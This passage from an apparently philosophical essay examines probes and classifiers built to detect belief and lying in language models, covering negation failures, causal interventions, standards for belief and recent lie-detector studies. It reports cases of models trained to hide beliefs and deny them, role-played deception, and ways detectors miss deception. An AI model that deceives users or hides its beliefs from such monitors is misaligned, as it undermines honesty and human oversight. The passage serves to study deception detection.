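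Working with the program's manufacturer, Obermeyer and colleagues found that predicting a combination of health and costs removed 84% of the bias they had measured. A reliabilist can correctly point out that this remedy required better labels, not a theory of content. But to see that the original labels were faulty, the researchers had to compare costs with separate records of patients' health, and to explain the gap, they had to understand how illness, access to care and spending affect one another. A reliabilist therefore needs to know how a network's labels came about, though she may not need to know how it reaches its outputs.

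## Classifiers trained to detect belief and deception in language models

Researchers discovered the fault in the health-cost labels because hospitals also recorded how ill their patients were. Researchers who try to detect lies in language models have no comparable records. They have trained classifiers to detect when a language model, which is itself a network, states something it internally represents as false, or when it is trying to mislead its users. These classifiers target a fact about what another network represents, so researchers may need a theory of content to label their examples as well as to interpret the classifiers' outputs.

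### How a probe works

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. A series of layers then adjusts the vectors, passing information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model uses the final vector to assign a probability to every possible next token. A probe is a separate, much smaller classifier that receives one of these vectors, not the text itself. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) explains why researchers usually take the vector from a late layer and from the end of the statement. In "The earth is round", only "round" comes late enough to receive information from all the other words.

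The simplest probes are linear. If h is the vector, a linear probe outputs

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where w · h multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the total, and the rest of the formula turns it into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers feed the language model many statements that they have labelled true or false, and adjust w and b until p is close to 1 for the true ones and close to 0 for the false ones. They then test the probe on new statements, preferably about a different subject. The weights define a direction in the space of possible vectors, and p rises as h moves along it, so people speak of looking for a model's "direction of truth".

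### Probes that failed on the word "not"

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 statements about six subjects, including animals, cities and inventions. About half were false. They trained probes, which were small neural networks a little more complex than linear probes, on five subjects and tested them on the sixth, with fairly impressive results. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta, and added a seventh set of statements, about capitals. They kept the best of ten probes each time and got accuracies from 69% for chemical elements to 97% for capitals, a set that overlapped with the statements about cities.

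They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes that had been right about 81% to 83% of scientific facts were right about only 37% to 41% of the negated ones, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would get a negated statement wrong whenever it got the original right, and so would score under 20%. These probes therefore fell between ignoring negation and handling it correctly. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised the score to only 53% to 60%. The probes had apparently learned a shortcut, much like the classifiers that relied on side markers in the Covid X-rays.

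Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method by Burns and colleagues (2022) that needs no labels. It uses pairs consisting of a statement and its negation. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two, training makes this quantity as small as possible, on average:

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises the probe when the probabilities it gives a statement and its negation don't add up to 1. The second stops it from answering 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues reported accuracies often above 80%, though only 62.1% for the one model they tested with the same type of architecture as LLaMA. On LLaMA, Levinstein and Herrmann's probes made both terms very small but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. At two of the three layers, the probes had mostly learned to detect negation, giving an average of at least 0.97 to statements without "not" and at most 0.04 to statements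 with it.

More varied sentences would probably have produced better probes, but Levinstein and Herrmann's main worry applies even to probes that handle negation correctly. Training or testing a probe with labels requires statements whose truth nobody disputes, and most true statements of that kind are also widely believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would score well, and the difference would matter only for disputed or unknown claims, where people would most like to use the probe. Mistakes in the labels make this problem worse. One of the "scientific facts" was that humans have five senses, and a probe that detected popular opinion would be more likely to match that label than one that detected truth. Training without labels doesn't solve the problem either, because the probability that a statement is "true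 and widely believed" and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1.

Many models have since surpassed the one used in these experiments, and later probes perform better, but it is still hard to find test statements about which popular opinion is wrong.

### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe that classified every statement correctly, including disputed ones, still might not be reading the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine forecasting share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. Your forecasts would be excellent and would depend entirely on information from your uncle, but they wouldn't be his beliefs, since he buys the shares he expects to rise.

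Suppose a model's vector contains just two numbers. The first is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and the model's answers depend on it. The second is 1 for statements that appear in encyclopedias, and nothing in the model depends on it. If all the true statements in a test appear in encyclopedias and none of the false ones do, a probe that reads only the second number is 100% accurate. Changing that number would reveal the problem, because the probe's output would change but the model's answers would not. Baker and colleagues make the same point about brains, arguing that information an experimenter can decode may not count as a representation if no other part of the system has access to it.

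A probe's output always depends causally on the model's activity, because that activity is its input. The activity may or may not also affect what the model does, and researchers test this by intervening on it. With a linear probe, they can replace the activation vector h with h − αw, where w is the probe's weight vector and α is a positive number. This always lowers the probe's output, and researchers can then check whether the model's answers change too.

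*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a well-known experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes to tell from its activity which squares held black or white pieces. When the researchers edited the activity so that the probe's reading for one square changed from black to white, the network made moves that suited a white piece there. Marks and Tegmark (2023) similarly asked a language model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true and, while it worked out the answer, altered its activity along a direction that might represent truth. If such changes systematically make the model's answers worse, the model was using that direction.

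This is much better evidence than accuracy, but it doesn't completely settle what the direction represents. If it represented "widely believed", and the model relied on popular opinion to judge truth, pushing the activity towards "not widely believed" could also change the answer from "true" to "false". To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to test the intervention on statements that are true but not widely believed.

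### Standards for belief

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) includes the requirement of use among three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property, such as whether a noun is plural. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to do its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards, all matters of degree, for the special case where the property is truth.

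Accuracy means that the beliefs the probe attributes to the model are mostly true on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. This follows an old idea that, to understand someone who speaks an unknown language, we start by assuming only that she is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Coherence means that the probe's readings fit together logically and stay the same when a statement is rephrased. For example, "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "The dog is to the left of the cup".

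Uniformity means that the same method of reading a model's beliefs works across subjects, so that a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about plants. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity, since the direction of truth seemed to differ between positive and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is partly for our convenience, since a model could track the truth in a piecemeal way that nobody could easily read.

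Use means that the model's output depends on the representation in a way that suits a belief. For example, if researchers shift the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain, that is some evidence of use. Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. A model that represents "people" as plural should continue with "are", but nobody can predict what it will do with a true belief without knowing its goal. True beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two would behave quite differently.

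The two lists divide as follows.

| | Statistical | Causal | About content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representing a property | Information | Use | Misrepresentation |
| Representing truth | Accuracy, coherence, uniformity | Use | Coherence, in part |

Coherence appears twice because someone has to decide which sentences mean the same thing before counting how often the readings for those sentences agree. Most of the standards for belief are statistical, and an ordinary held-out test with enough variety could check them. The uncle's reversed predictions would pass all three statistical standards and fail only the standard of use.

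Philosophers disagree about whether the capacity to misrepresent belongs on the list of requirements for representation. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for truth, since anything that can mark a sentence as true can mark the wrong one. Chalmers sees it as a test for theories of content, not as something that helps determine what a state represents. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support success at a particular task, so accuracy alone explains little. On the other side, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a network that compares pairs of inputs. When the network gives a wrong label, it seems natural to explain the error by saying that one part misrepresented two different inputs as the same. That explanation requires more than a correlation between the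 part's activity and the inputs.

Chalmers adds that understanding an AI system requires knowing its attitudes to whole propositions. He calls the search for these attitudes propositional interpretability. Knowing that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active isn't enough, because the system might be representing "don't kill humans". The attitude matters too, since a system that believes a certain group is often refused loans is very different from one that has this as a goal. Probes can sometimes read something like belief, at least in small artificial worlds where researchers know all the facts, but it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals. This is a serious gap for detecting deception, which normally involves a goal as well as a belief.

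### What recent detectors achieve

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on the internal activity of models prompted to be honest or to lie. They reported catching at least 96% of lies with a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute, found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold, and got 73.2% after correcting it. They also describe a finding by Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) that such probes often did little better than chance on Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies.

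Cooney and colleagues then ran a larger comparison of four detectors. Two were probes, including a new one trained on the model's activity after a follow-up question about whether it had lied. A third used the probabilities the model assigned to different answers. The fourth was another language model that read the chain of thought, the reasoning many models write before they reply.

In the first half of the study, the researchers prompted 31 models to lie or be honest about trivia questions that the models answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. In the second half, the researchers trained 13 models to hide something. One kind of model behaves as though its user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine ending and gives the user's sex as the reason in its chain of thought.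 But when asked directly whether the user is male or female, it replies that it has no information.

The study reports balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's success rates on lies and on honest replies, so guessing gives 0.5. For the three detectors that didn't read the chain of thought, median scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.85 when prompts told the models to lie. On the models trained to lie, the median was 0.65 for the new probe and 0.52 and 0.50 for the other two. The detector that read the chain of thought scored 0.82.

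A fall from 0.85 to 0.5 looks like the failures of X-ray classifiers at new hospitals. The detectors may have responded to something that goes with being told to lie, and the trained models had received no such instruction. Another possible explanation, which has no parallel in the X-ray studies, is that the trained models weren't lying, so there were no lies to detect. Cooney and colleagues took care to exclude this for their own models. But when they surveyed seven families of earlier models that other researchers had trained to lie or hide something, they found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Some published failures and successes may therefore reflect bad labels.

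Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive without lying, by making statements that are misleading but not false. A probe for statements the model represents as false targets the wrong property in these cases, however accurately it detects lies.

### Who decides what counts as a lie

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the labelled examples needed to tell whether a deception detector works. They focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Labelling a reply as deceptive in this sense requires knowing what the model believes and intends.

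Much deceptive behaviour involves no intention to create a false belief. A stick insect misleads birds without doing anything. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it into the garden, without any thought of what its owner will believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably producing a trained response, not trying to convince her that the answers are true. Distinguishing intentional deception from such behaviour takes experiments, such as testing whether the behaviour changes when the other party is plainly suspicious.

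A second problem is that researchers often get models to deceive by having them role-play. A model playing a character may not be lying, just as an actor who says false things on stage isn't lying to the audience. In one test from a benchmark called MASK, the model is a secret agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told him that all was well, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. It is unclear whether Gemini was lying to anyone.

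Third, a prompt can change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have this effect, and a simple request to stop role-playing nearly always worked with the MASK characters. They conclude that the first prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about what it was. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, even though it contradicts what Gemini says elsewhere.

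These decisions can change which detector scores higher on a test. Suppose a test contains 100 honest replies, 60 plain lies and 40 falsehoods told in character. One detector flags all 100 falsehoods, and another flags only the 60 plain lies. If speaking in character counts as lying, the first detector is 100% accurate and the second is 80% accurate, and the scores swap if it doesn't.

A cancer classifier avoids this problem because a pathologist can check its output against a biopsy. She can be wrong, but she doesn't have to decide what any internal state represents. A hospital can stipulate that the output "1" means cancer, and researchers can likewise stipulate that a detector's output "1" means the language model is lying. But whether the detector's output is true depends on the content of the model's states, which researchers can't settle by stipulation. The reply that people can assign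 a content without having a theory of it therefore works well for X-ray software but is not enough here. Researchers need at least enough of a theory to say whether a given falsehood conflicts with what the model believes.

Psychologists study people's beliefs without having agreed on a theory of content, but they have much more evidence to go on than researchers who study language models. Someone who would rather get a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't collect the dollar and may not care about it. We can guess what an animal wants, usually food, safety or a mate, and infer what it believes from what it does. According to Smith and colleagues, we are often unsure both what a language model wants and what it believes, and its only actions in a conversation are more statements.

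The available theories can also imply different labels for the same model. Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts its behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth, partly because the behavioural evidence is so limited. If a model's behaviour fitted a belief perfectly but its internal activity contained no readable sign of that belief, the model would have the belief on the first approach, but there would be little point in attributing it on the second.

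### Labels from behaviour and from training

One reply is to define a lie by behaviour. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses examples from Liars' Bench in which an answer counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got wrong a question it otherwise answers correctly. Applying this rule requires no theory of belief, and a held-out test then measures how well a probe predicts the resulting labels.

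That is a good target, but it measures a conflict between answers given in different circumstances. The rule assumes that the model's belief stays the same when the prompt changes, which the Qwen case makes doubtful, and it counts role-play as lying. It can also mislabel replies that aren't role-play. In an early version of one Liars' Bench test, a user says he will build a biological weapon if the model gives the right letter in a multiple-choice question. Gemma, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately frustrating him. The answer is false, but a model that immediately admits this is hardly trying to deceive.

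The other reply is to train a known belief into a model. In one method, researchers write many documents about an imaginary world in which some claim is true and train the model on them. Smith and colleagues once hoped this would solve the problem. But training doesn't guarantee that the model believes the claim, and one study they cite found that the method sometimes fails, especially when the claim is implausible. Checking whether the training has worked raises the same difficulties as finding out what any other model believes.

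Cooney and colleagues' trained models are the best attempt so far, because the hidden belief shows in the chain of thought and affects tasks outside the training data. It changes the French endings in a model's translations, for example, so it is more than a form of words. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity, however. They have to detect a hidden belief to show that a model holds it, so they can build tests only from lies that are already detectable in some setting. They also selected models whose beliefs were readable in the chain of thought, which favoured the detector that reads it, and that detector did best. Smith and colleagues had warned about a related effect. If researchers label replies as deceptive only when the deception appears in the written reasoning, their test can't show whether a detector finds deception in general or only deception that the model has put into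 words.

How much causal grounding a detector needs depends on its use. Cooney and colleagues describe a "weak hope" that detectors will help auditors decide where to look. A detector can do this even if it responds to something that merely accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour, and behavioural labels may be enough to test it. Their "strong hope" is that a detector could support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a certain goal" with at least 95% confidence. They think the weak hope is plausible but the strong one is well beyond current methods.
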